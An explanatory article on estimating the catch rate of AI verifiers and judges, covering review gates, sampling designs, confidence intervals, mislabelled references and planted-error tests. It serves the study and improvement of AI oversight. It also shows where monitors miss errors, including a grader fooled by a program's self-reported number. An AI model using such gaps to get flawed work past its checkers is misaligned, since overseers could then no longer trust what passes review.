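# Estimating the catch rate of AI verifiers and combining it with producer confidence

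## What a catch rate measures

AI systems now check a good deal of the work that other AI systems produce. One model, the producer, writes code, answers a question or drafts a report. A second model, the checker (sometimes the same model under different instructions), reads the result and either passes it or flags it as wrong. How much anyone can trust an output that has passed depends on how often the producer is wrong and on the catch rate, which is the share of the producer's wrong outputs that the checker flags.

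OpenAI's Codex writes code changes, and a reviewer built on the same underlying model reads them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a merge) written entirely by Codex, and that 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. Both figures cover only what the reviewer commented on, so neither is a catch rate. A catch rate also requires a count of the errors the reviewer missed, and someone has to look for those errors to count them.

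### The two-by-two table

Suppose a producer writes 1,000 code changes and the checker gives a verdict on each. Someone then establishes which changes were really right, using an expert, a test or a proof. That judgement is the reference label. The counts here are invented:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Right | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

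Five rates come out of it.

- The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags: 30 of 50, or 60%. The other 20 are missed errors.
- The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of right outputs that the checker flags: 38 of 950, or 4%.
- The precision of flags is the share of flagged outputs that really are wrong: 30 of 68, or 44%.
- The base error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong before any check: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
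- The residual error rate is the share of passed outputs that are wrong: 20 of 932, or about 2.1%.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so unlike precision and the residual error rate, they don't depend on how many of the producer's outputs are wrong. If the producer gets worse, so that 200 of the 1,000 changes are wrong, while c stays at 60% and f at 4%, the checker flags 120 wrong changes and 32 right ones. The residual error rate more than quadruples, to 9.4%, while precision rises from 44% to 79%, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

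Real reviews show the same dependence. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three of Anthropic's Claude models review 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but by stricter labels 55 were wrong and 35 right. Claude Opus 5.5 at its medium effort setting rejected 29 of the wrong patches and 2 of the right ones, so c was 53% and f was 6%. Shen and colleagues calculate that, at those rates, about 9% of accepted patches would be wrong if a sixth of incoming patches were wrong, and about 33% if half were.

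Applying c and f from one stream to another this way assumes that they stay the same when the producer changes. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same assumption to correct AI judges' scores and calls it a strong one.

### Figures that hide the catch rate

At a 5% error rate, a checker that passes all of 1,000 changes gives the right verdict on 950, so it is 95% accurate even though it catches no errors. The checker in the table stops 30 of the 50 errors but gives the right verdict on 942 changes, so it is 94.2% accurate. Choosing between them on accuracy would mean choosing the one that catches no errors.

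Judges in actual use come close to this. Jain and colleagues asked 14 language models to judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school students, and compared the verdicts with human labels for six of the feedback-writing models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would be roughly 91% accurate while missing three-quarters of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, at 53.5%, but also the highest false-alarm rate, rejecting 16.2% of the valid feedback. Its accuracy on the same mix would be about 82%, so a ranking by accuracy would place it well below a judge that catches about half as many errors.

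Raw agreement with human raters is accuracy with the humans as the reference, so it has the same defect. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement two raters would reach by chance, gives the rubber stamp a zero. But *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects to using kappa to choose a judge, because it measures whether two raters label consistently, not whether the judge is right, and because its value depends on how rare errors are. For the invented checker, with c and f unchanged, kappa is 0.48 when 5% of changes are wrong and 0.62 when 20% are.

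Two summaries avoid that dependence. Balanced accuracy is the average of c and 1 − f, and Youden's J is c − f. The rubber stamp scores 50% on balanced accuracy and zero on J. Either is a fair way to rank checkers, but a checker with c at 60% and f at 4% gets the same score as one with c at 96% and f at 40%, even though the two suit different jobs. It's therefore better to report both c and f.

Vendors tend to know the precision of their reviewer's flags, because users supply the data whenever they dismiss a comment. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, but gives no catch rate. (Anthropic also leaves the decision to approve a pull request to a human.) OpenAI chose to favour precision over catches in its deployed reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues explain that a comment is worth posting when the expected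 saving from a real bug exceeds the cost of a human checking the comment plus the expected damage from a false alarm. That seems sensible for a tool that people can switch off, but it also means that when the tool posts no comments, this is weaker evidence that the code is correct than the quality of its comments would suggest.

An AI reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most of the problems in the work it reviews. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran nine review systems on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the known defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. The pattern was similar for scientific reviewing in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where GPT-5.4 reached 93.81% precision but raised only 26.55% of the points that human reviewers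 had made and expert annotators had fully endorsed.

### The same quantity under different names

Most of these rates have standard names from medical testing and machine learning, but the names are easy to misread because their meaning depends on which outcome counts as "positive". If the checker is meant to detect errors, an error is the positive case, and the catch rate is its recall, sensitivity or true positive rate. The same three terms refer to the share of correct answers it accepts if it is meant to judge correctness, because "correct" is then the positive case.

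Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat "correct" as the positive class. Sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that the judge calls a correct response correct, which is 1 − f. Specificity, q₀, is the probability that it calls an incorrect response incorrect, which is the catch rate. In their running example, the judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct responses and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its catch rate is 0.7. A reader who mistook the sensitivity for the catch rate would overstate the catch rate by 20 percentage points. They also describe an extreme judge with perfect sensitivity (q₁ = 1) and a catch rate of zero (q₀ = 0), which calls every response correct and so gives any producer a measured accuracy of 100%.

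Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as solvers and verifiers. They use the same convention but report the false positive rate instead of specificity. A false positive is a wrong answer accepted, so the catch rate is one minus the false positive rate, and their false negative rate is the false-alarm rate f. Their "precision" is the share of accepted answers that are right, whereas in a code-review paper it would normally mean the share of flags that are correct. They define a verifier's gain as this precision minus the solver's accuracy, which equals the base error rate minus the residual error rate. In the invented table, the gain is 5% minus 2.1%, or 2.9 percentage points.

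*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for systems that look for fabricated citations, uses the opposite convention. It counts a fabricated citation as a positive, so a false positive is a valid citation that was flagged. Some papers avoid the problem by using plain names. *FormaFin* (2026), which describes a system that checks language models' financial analyses against formulas, reports "errors caught", "false flags" and "accepted correct". Readers can understand its results without knowing which case counts as positive. For example, one of the models the system checked answered only 24.1% of questions correctly, but 99.0% of the answers that passed were correct.

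| | Lee and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | *HALLMARK* | Shen and colleagues | *FormaFin* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, c | specificity, q₀ | 1 − false positive rate | detection rate | 1 − false success | errors caught |
| False-alarm rate, f | 1 − sensitivity (1 − q₁) | false negative rate | false positive rate | false alarm | false flags |
| 1 − residual error rate | | precision | | true success | accepted correct |

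This mix-up can lead readers to misinterpret published results. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey, cites a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives on a set of mathematics problems. In that survey a false positive is a wrong answer accepted, so the verifier missed about a third of the errors. Under *HALLMARK*'s convention, the same figure would mean that the verifier rejected about a third of the correct answers. *VerifierBench* (2026), which had 19 models write programs to verify the work of AI agents, counts valid work accepted as a true positive. It found true positive rates between 21.1% and 70.2%, while the catch rates ran from 79.2% to 96.3%. The programs' main weakness was therefore that they rejected too much valid work.

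### What counts as an error, and what counts as a catch

Even with the names straight, two people can look at the same reviews and report different catch rates, because they have counted different things.

A catch rate depends on which patches are labelled wrong. Shen and colleagues label a patch wrong mainly because it fails a strengthened test. A model later coded the failures and classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as cases where the original request may not have required the behaviour tested. Without those 32, Opus at medium effort catches 14 of 23 (61%), compared with 53% on the full set. Opus catches five of the six patches where the behaviour was coded as clearly required by the request. Six patches are too few to estimate a rate, and no human repeated the coding, but the higher catch rate is plausible because some of the apparent misses may have been reasonable verdicts.

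The catch rate also depends on the unit counted. In a hypothetical set of 100 code changes, 20 are wrong. Fifteen of these contain one defect each and the other five contain five each, for a total of 40 defects. The checker flags all five changes with multiple defects and identifies two defects in each. It also flags seven of the single-defect changes and identifies the defect in each. Counted by whole output, it has caught 12 of 20, or 60%. Counted by defect, it has caught 17 of 40, or 42.5%. If the 40 defects fall into eight recurring patterns and the checker has found at least one instance of six of them, its catch rate by pattern is 75%.

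All three figures are correct, but they answer different questions. If a flag blocks the change, the rate by output matters. If the producer gets the change back and repairs only what the checker named, the rate by defect matters, because the five messy changes return with three defects each and only seven of the 20 wrong changes end up right. A team that wants to know which kinds of failure it has never heard about needs the rate by pattern. Converting one rate into another requires the full list of defects. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report that their automated gate on an ordering agent surfaced 2 of 9 recurring patterns in one batch and none of 23 separate defects in a larger, overlapping batch. They declined to merge the two results into a single rate.

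A benchmark's design often determines the unit of a catch rate, without much discussion. Pereira and colleagues label one defect per pull request and count a catch only when a comment identifies that defect. They count a comment that correctly reports another bug as a valid suggestion. Their figure of about one third for the best systems is therefore a catch rate for labelled defects, and it may underestimate how often those systems object to a bad pull request. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), from OpenAI, used separate scores for whether a critique caught one particular bug specified in advance and whether it missed any clear and severe issue.

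The severity of defects can also affect the catch rate. In CR-Bench-v2, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of high-severity defects and 27.0% of medium-severity ones when it critiqued and revised its own review. GPT-5-mini showed nearly the same gap, but two smaller open-weight models showed no clear gap. For a model like GPT-5.2, a pooled catch rate will rise with the share of serious defects in the sample, even if the model and its instructions stay the same.

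Written rules also differ on whether a flag has to be for the right reason. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) confirms a match only if the checker's comment names a specific issue, a human reviewer identified the same underlying issue, both concern the same file or functional area, and both would lead to the same kind of code change. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compares a bot's suggestions with the fixes that developers made after review, so defects that nobody fixed aren't counted. Matching by location alone would be too loose, because it could count a comment that misses the problem. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes an instruction file for coding agents that referred to a directory that didn't exist. A human reviewer objected, but the AI reviewer commented on the same passage only to praise the folder structure.

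In Shen and colleagues' study, the catch rate depends on what counts as a catch. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches. Of those rejections, 21 named the defect that the strengthened test checks, three named it in part, and five named something else. In another 12 reviews, Opus described the defect in its feedback but passed the patch. So the catch rate is 53% if any rejection counts, 38% if the rejection must name the defect, and 60% if the review only has to mention the defect, whatever the verdict. These figures need some caution because Claude models coded the reasons with no human check, and two of the three authors belong to a project that builds an AI review gate. The 38% probably understates how often Opus rejected a wrong patch for a good reason. In a cross-check of 27 rejections of wrong patches, drawn from all three models, 24 reported a real defect within the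 request, including five that had been coded as "something else".

The 53% figure is the right one for estimating the residual error rate of a pass/fail gate, because a patch rejected for a bad reason is still rejected. For a reviewer whose comments go to someone who will fix the code, the right figure is 38% or a little more. The 60% figure measures what the model can notice, which is useful only if something downstream reads the feedback. With Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent, for example, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 rounds, but the gate blocked none of them.

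The catch rate also depends, to a lesser degree, on how a study counts reviews that produce no usable verdict. Shen and colleagues count a malformed verdict as a failure to accept, so it is a catch if the patch is wrong and a false alarm if the patch is right. Their smaller models returned 15 malformed verdicts in 540 reviews, too few to matter much. Among the judges that Jain and colleagues tested, 9.7% of labels were missing before repairs, which is enough that the rule for handling them can change the result by several points.

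### Producer confidence

The catch rate describes the checker. The corresponding number for the producer is its confidence, p, which is the probability before any check that a given output is right. The producer may state p directly, or p may be derived from other evidence, such as how often the producer reaches the same answer over repeated attempts. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the observed frequency of right outputs, so that about 90% of the outputs given 90% confidence are right.

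Calibrated confidence averages one minus the base error rate, which is 95% for the 1,000 invented code changes. The producer could reach that average by marking every change at 95%, which is calibrated but doesn't help find the 50 wrong ones. It could also mark 900 changes at 99% and 100 at 59%, which is also calibrated and puts 41 of the 50 errors among the 100 changes marked at 59%. If a producer gives no confidence, p has to be one minus the base error rate for every output.

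Bayes' rule combines p with c and f to give the probability that a passed output is right. If p is 95% for a change, a pass from the checker in the table raises the probability that the change is right to 912 out of 932, or 97.9%. This calculation applies one catch rate to all 50 errors, but the checker may well catch a smaller share of the nine errors made with high confidence than of the 41 made with low confidence.

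## Estimating the catch rate from a labelled sample

In the invented table, all 1,000 code changes had labels, so we could read c and f directly. When a checker handles thousands of outputs a day, nobody labels them all. A team labels a sample and infers the rest, and its estimate of the catch rate depends heavily on which outputs it picks.

### Labels on flags alone

Flagged outputs take the least extra work to label because somebody looks at them anyway. Suppose labellers confirm 60 of 100 flags. The precision is 60%, but the catch rate could be almost anything. It is 95% if the verifier missed three errors and 5% if it missed 1,140. Labelling more flags improves the estimate of precision but doesn't narrow the range of possible catch rates.

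Anthropic's code reviewer, for example, raises findings on 84% of pull requests over 1,000 lines and on 31% of those under 50 lines. Estimating a catch rate per pull request would require searching for errors in the remaining 16% and 69%, however accurate the findings are.

Medical researchers call the resulting mistake partial verification bias. Patients with a positive test are more likely to get the reference test, such as a biopsy, than patients with a negative one. The review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that researchers who then drop everyone without the reference test overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity.

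Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans have a biopsy, so there are probably about 50 cancers among all 400. Scaling up in the same way gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

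This correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, scales each row of the table up to its full size. It works if the choice of whom to verify depends only on the test result. In that case, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the test's predictive values (for an AI checker, precision and one minus the residual error rate) are unbiased even without the correction. They can be biased if other information about the patient also affects the choice.

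User complaints badly violate that condition. Nearly every pass that draws a complaint is wrong, so scaling up from complaints would put the error rate among passes near 100%. Treating the complaints as a full list of the misses would leave out every error that no user noticed. The labelled passes must be drawn at random or with known probabilities.

Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for the relevant ones. Relevant documents correspond to errors, and the discard pile to the passes. Lawyers usually audit the search with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discard pile and count the relevant documents. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives one reason the test is popular: when relevant documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection has to be very large to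 be useful.

The elusion test estimates only how many relevant documents are in the discard pile. Estimating a catch rate also requires the number of true catches, and taking that number from the reviewers' own decisions can make the estimate far too high. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical case. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and the software discards another 4 million unread. In a sample from the discard pile, 2% of documents are relevant, which implies 80,000 missed documents and a recall of 76% if the reviewers made no mistakes. Samples from the other two piles then show that 10% of the documents marked relevant are irrelevant, and 40% of those marked irrelevant are relevant. That leaves 225,000 true catches out of 605,000 relevant documents, a recall of 37%.

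The article's author works for an e-discovery firm and advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter audits, and the 40% error rate among rejected documents looks chosen for effect. But the article also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave that found a similar gap in a real case. An elusion sample found no relevant documents in the discard pile, which implied 100% recall, but an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection put recall at 64%. The difference came from relevant documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected.

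When a second reader, human or model, can dismiss an AI gate's flags, any real errors among the dismissed flags reach users just as missed errors do. An audit of the whole gate therefore needs a sample of dismissed flags as well as unflagged outputs.

### A worked example

A checker has read 10,000 outputs, flagged 800 of them and passed 9,200. The team labels 200 flags and 400 passes, choosing at random within each group. (These counts are invented too.)

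| | Outputs | Labelled | Wrong among labelled | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 120 | 480 |
| Passed | 9,200 | 400 | 8 | 184 |

In the sample, 60% of the flagged outputs are wrong, which scales up to 480 caught errors. Of the passed outputs, 2% are wrong, which scales up to 184 missed errors. So c is 480 / (480 + 184), or about 0.72. The remaining 9,336 outputs are right, and the checker flagged 320 of them, so f is about 0.034. If the team had labelled only the passed outputs and assumed that all 800 flags were real catches, it would have put c at 0.81.

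Most of the uncertainty in the estimate of 0.72 comes from the eight missed errors. Each one stands for 23 passes, so c would have been 0.70 if we had found nine and 0.75 if we had found seven.

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval contains every error rate among the passes for which a result at least this high and a result at least this low each have a probability of at least 2.5%. For 8 errors in 400 passes, it runs from 0.87% to 3.9%. In 9,200 passes, that would be between 80 and 359 missed errors. With 480 caught errors, c is then between 480/839 and 480/560, or roughly 0.57 to 0.86.

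That calculation treats the 480 as known, which makes little difference. The exact interval for 120 real errors out of 200 flags is about 53% to 67%. If the 184 missed errors were known and only the caught ones uncertain, c would lie between 0.70 and 0.74. The standard error is about 64 for the missed count and about 28 for the caught count, and an extra missed error changes c more than an extra caught one does, so about 97% of the variance of c comes from the passes.

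Wilson's interval is a common alternative that doesn't need special software. For a share m found among n labels, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For the passes, this gives 1.0% to 3.9%, and therefore a range of 0.57 to 0.84 for c. The exact interval is the more cautious of the two. Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics*, the documentation for an AI document reviewer, uses it for recall and notes that it becomes lopsided near 0% and 100%. If a sample shows 99% recall, the true figure can be at most one point higher but could be much lower.

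The usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors ignores this lopsidedness. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compared several methods for document searches and found that such intervals often contain the true recall less frequently than they should. It recommends simulation instead. The analyst starts from a weak prior on the number of relevant documents in each group (both parameters set to one half), updates it on the sample, draws many pairs of plausible totals and calculates recall from each pair. The interval is the middle 95% of the results, which in this example would run from about 0.58 to 0.85.

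The estimate itself can also be too high on average. In one of Webber's scenarios, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 25%. An auditor who labels 100 retrieved documents and 100 of the 100,000 unretrieved ones would, on average, estimate 31%. The bias shrinks as the sample grows. In the 10,000-output example, it is under one percentage point.

### When the sample contains no misses

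A sample with no missed errors gives an estimated catch rate of 100%. Cronin and Vickers give an example in which they vary the number of cancers found in the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 57% with five cancers, 77% with two, 87% with one, and 100% with none. They also found a published study of a cervical cancer test, with 435 participants, that reported 100% sensitivity after correction because it had no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered the estimate to 70%.

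The rule of three is a more sensible way to interpret a sample with no errors. If a share m of the passes is wrong, the chance that n random passes are all right is (1 − m)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when m is about 3/n. So if 400 sampled passes are all right, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.75% of all passes are wrong. For 9,200 passes, that means at most 69 missed errors, and c is at least 0.87 if 480 errors were caught. If the team samples only 50 passes and all are right, the limit is 6%, or 552 missed errors, and the team can say only that c is at least 0.47.

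If the true error rate among the passes is 2%, a team that labels only 50 of them has a 36% chance of finding no errors and reporting a perfect checker. Webber points out that this gives people evaluating their own systems a perverse incentive to label fewer passes, since a smaller sample is less likely to reveal embarrassing errors. Reporting the interval removes this incentive, because a small sample has a visibly poor lower limit even when it contains no errors.

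### How many labels

If the team draws outputs at random from the whole stream, only the wrong ones help estimate the catch rate c. To estimate c to within d, the team needs about 1.96² × c(1 − c)/d² wrong outputs. For c = 0.8 and d = 0.05, that is 246. At a base error rate of 5%, the team has to label about 4,900 outputs to find that many.

| Catch rate | Wrong outputs needed for ±5 points | Random labels at a 5% error rate | Random labels at a 1% error rate |
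|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 384 | 7,700 | 38,400 |
| 0.8 | 246 | 4,900 | 24,600 |
| 0.9 | 138 | 2,800 | 13,800 |

These numbers are large compared with what most studies of AI checkers can collect. Shen and colleagues measured 53% on 55 wrong patches, and Wilson's formula gives an interval of 40% to 65% around that figure. Accepting plus or minus 10 points cuts the required sample to a quarter, but that is still about 1,200 random labels at c = 0.8 and a 5% error rate. The need for so many labels is a big reason to use planted errors, which a team doesn't have to search for.

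The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and often they aren't. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions in which experts marked the errors. The law portion has 522 annotated sentences from only 40 solutions. A checker that misreads a question will probably misjudge several sentences, so they carry less information than 522 unrelated outputs would. Recchia and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole clusters instead of single sentences when they calculate intervals. The same problem arises with code changes from one repository or answers built from one faulty template.

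### Where to spend the labels

Splitting the sample by verdict, as the team in the example did, does little to reduce the standard error of c. A random sample of 600 from all 10,000 outputs would include about 40 wrong ones and give a standard error of about 0.07, roughly the same as the team's split into 200 flags and 400 passes. The random sample does about as well because it includes around 550 passes, which account for nearly all the uncertainty. Labelling 60 flags and 540 passes would have lowered the standard error slightly, to 0.064, but would have given a poor estimate of precision.

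Dividing the passes into groups, or stratifying them, gives a larger gain. Suppose the producer stated low confidence in 1,200 of the 9,200 passes, and those 1,200 contain 120 of the 184 missed errors. The error rate is then 10% in the low-confidence group and 0.8% in the other 8,000.

If the team labels both groups at the same rate, the standard error of the missed count falls only from 64 to 63. Labelling the low-confidence passes more heavily helps more. The best split makes the number of labels in each group proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation, √(m(1 − m)). This gives about 134 labels for the 1,200 low-confidence passes and 266 for the rest, and reduces the standard error of the missed count to about 54. Without dividing up the passes, the team would need about 577 labels on them instead of 400 to get the same standard error. With the best split, the standard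 error of c falls from 0.071 to 0.060.

The team doesn't know the error rates before it labels anything, so it has to guess the split or run a small pilot. A bad guess makes the estimate only somewhat less precise. If confidence were unrelated to the misses, the same split would give a standard error of about 70 instead of 64. The estimate would still be unbiased, because the team scales each group up by its own sampling rate.

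The large, confident group is the bigger worry. With 266 labels and an error rate of 0.8%, the team expects to find about two missed errors there, but has a 12% chance of finding none. If it finds none, it would estimate that all the missed errors are among the low-confidence passes, and might conclude that confident outputs need no auditing. The rule of three guards against this, since finding no errors in 266 labels is compatible with up to 90 errors among the group's 8,000 passes.

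### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends this idea by giving every output its own chance of selection. Suppose one pass has a 12% chance of being in the sample and another has a 3% chance. If both are sampled and turn out to be wrong, the first counts as 1/0.12, or about 8 missed errors, and the second as 1/0.03, or about 33. Adding these weights over all the misses in the sample gives an unbiased estimate of the total number of missed errors, even if the scores used to set the selection chances were poor.

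Pinterest has run a system like this every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, wanted to know what share of the views on the platform went to content that breaks a given rule. Such content is rare, so a plain random sample would contain few examples of it. Pinterest already has models that score content for risk, and the system gives each item the weight

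w = Cᵛ × (sᵍ + ε),

where C is the number of views that day, s is the risk score, v and g are adjustable exponents, and ε is a small positive constant. An item's chance of selection on each draw, q, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. A language model then labels the selected items. Each item's views are divided by q, and the estimate is the total of these for violating items over the total for all selected items.

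Using the risk score increased the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy, compared with sampling in proportion to views alone. The scores affect only which items the system selects, so if the scoring model gets worse, the intervals should widen but the estimate shouldn't shift. When Dobi and colleagues replace the scoring model, they check this by running the old and new versions side by side and confirming that the estimates agree within their uncertainty.

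Pinterest measures how common violations are rather than a catch rate, but the same method works for both. The items would be the checker's passes, and s would be the estimated chance that a pass is wrong, perhaps based on the producer's confidence or a second checker. C would be 1 for every pass, or the number of people affected if the team wanted to weight the catch rate by harm.

Dobi and colleagues warn that a few heavily weighted items can dominate a day's estimate when violations are very rare. For a catch rate, those items would be errors that both the producer and the scoring model were confident about. The constant ε helps by keeping every item's chance of selection above zero, and a team worried about confident errors should probably set it high.

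Pinterest's dashboards also show an effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is useful as a warning, but taking it literally can mislead. For the split into 134 and 266 passes, the formula gives about 337, even though those 400 labels were as informative as 577 ordinary ones. The formula accounts for the precision lost to uneven weights but not for the precision gained by sampling more heavily where the errors are.

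### Choosing a representative sample

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a team can collect only 5 to 50 human labels. An unbiased estimate from so few labels may be too noisy to use, so the method gives up unbiasedness in exchange for a smaller typical error. It needs scores from several other language models on every item. It draws 20 random subsets of the size the team can label, measures how well the judge under test agrees with the other models in each subset, and keeps the subset where that agreement is closest to the agreement over the full set. Humans then label only that subset.

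Across 15 sets of human ratings and five judges, Metric Match reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection, and it reached the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels. The benefit is less certain for a team that will use it only once, because Metric Match beat random selection in only 53.8% of single trials, and in about half of them with 50 labels.

It is also unclear whether the method would help with catch rates. Unell and colleagues tested it mainly on correlations between judges' and humans' scores on short rating scales, and they caution against confusing this kind of reliability with accuracy. Their method depends on the other models' scores approximating human scores well. That is doubtful for missed errors, because the other models may well miss the same errors as the checker. A subset can then look representative but contain too few of the misses. Stratified and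 importance sampling also use model scores, but poor scores only make their estimates less precise.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Everything so far takes the labels as the truth, and labellers make mistakes in both directions.

Labellers can overlook an error and mark a wrong output as right. The estimate of c stays unbiased only if they are no more likely to overlook errors the checker missed than errors it caught. In the worked example, suppose labellers overlook 20% of all errors, whatever the checker's verdict. They would find 384 of the 480 caught errors and 147 of the 184 missed ones, and the estimate of c would still be 0.72. If they instead overlooked 10% of the caught errors and 40% of the missed ones, they would find 432 and 110, and the estimate would rise to 0.80.

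The uneven pattern seems more likely in practice. Errors that are hard for the checker to detect are often hard for people to detect too, and a labeller who has read the checker's comment on a flagged output knows where to look. A language model used as the labeller, as at Pinterest, may miss the same errors as the checker. Pinterest sends a random subsample of items to human reviewers partly to track such labelling errors.

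Hiding the verdict from the labellers removes the part of the problem caused by the checker's comments. In legal review, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that a recall estimate is valid only if the people judging relevance work independently of the process under test. They propose mixing blinded judgements into the review. Relativity, by contrast, treats the human coding as correct when it calculates validation statistics, and leaves customers to check for human error.

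Using different standards for flags and passes causes a related problem, called differential verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test, an angiogram. For the other 74, the researchers relied on finding no later evidence of an embolism. A team does much the same if experts study every flag but a pass counts as right unless its tests fail. The count of missed errors then leaves out those the tests don't cover, so the estimate of c is too high.

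Labellers can also call a right output wrong. Each such mistake among the passes creates a phantom miss, and right passes are so numerous that even a low rate of these mistakes can greatly reduce the measured catch rate. The example has 9,016 right passes. If labellers wrongly reject 1% of them, they add about 90 phantom misses to the 184 real ones, and the measured c falls from 0.72 to about 0.64. The same 1% among the 320 right flags adds only three phantom catches. The effect is larger when wrong outputs are rarer. With a quarter as many wrong outputs and the same true c and f, the measured catch rate would be about 0.46.

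Automated tests make this kind of mistake too. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built hidden test programs to grade coding agents on reviving and reconstructing software, and logged 28 defects in their own graders. Of these, 24 caused graders to reject correct work and two caused them to accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. The imbalance may partly reflect how the defects were found, since people are more likely to investigate when a strong model fails a task than when it passes. One grader accepted a fluid-dynamics program that computed no flow, because the grader relied on a number that the program reported about itself.

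Phantom misses take fairly little work to remove. With a 1% mistake rate, about 12 of the 400 labelled passes would be marked as wrong, four of them by mistake, and a second expert can recheck all 12 in an afternoon. But rechecking only those 12 won't find errors that the first labeller overlooked. To estimate how many there are, the second expert also has to relabel a random sample of the passes marked as right, preferably without knowing how they were marked.

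Some outputs have no clear right answer, and experts may never agree on them. Recchia and colleagues counted only 222 of the 319 items in their medical portion as reliable, and 120 of the 192 in a portion on Lojban, an artificial language. Dropping the rest makes the benchmark cleaner, but the catch rate then describes only clear-cut cases. A team measuring its own checker can keep the unsettled outputs and calculate c twice, counting them all as right and then all as wrong. If the experts in the example agree that eight of the 400 labelled passes are wrong but can't settle another four, c is 0.72 if all four are right and 0.63 if all four are wrong, before allowing for sampling error.

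## Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A team can avoid most of the work of finding errors by inserting known errors into outputs it believes are right and counting how many the checker catches. At a 5% base error rate, 90 planted errors give an estimate about as precise as labelling 1,800 random outputs, which would contain about 90 errors. But this estimate is the catch rate for planted errors, and the producer's own errors may be much harder to catch.

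### Planting the errors and scoring the checker

The team first needs outputs that are right, and these are harder to get than they might seem. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built the AI Correctness Checker, which uses GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries. To measure its catch rate, they planted errors in five conference papers that some of them had co-written. But even papers accepted at good conferences can contain errors. The checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published papers, and people who reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes confirmed 263. So a paper with planted errors will usually contain other errors too.

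Next, a person or a language model inserts the errors and records each one's location and the correct version. Some insertions fail. In *FormalRx* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 produced about 70,000 candidate errors in formal translations of mathematical statements, and the researchers kept the 52,521 that compiled and passed a second model's check. A harmless change left in the set counts as a miss when the checker rightly ignores it. If a tenth of the planted "errors" are harmless and the checker ignores them all, a true catch rate of 80% will be measured as 72%.

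A planted error must also be detectable from what the checker can see. If someone changes a result in a paper's abstract and in every table, no reader could tell. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and left the contradicting text, table or figure in place each time, so a careful reviewer could find the error by comparing the two.

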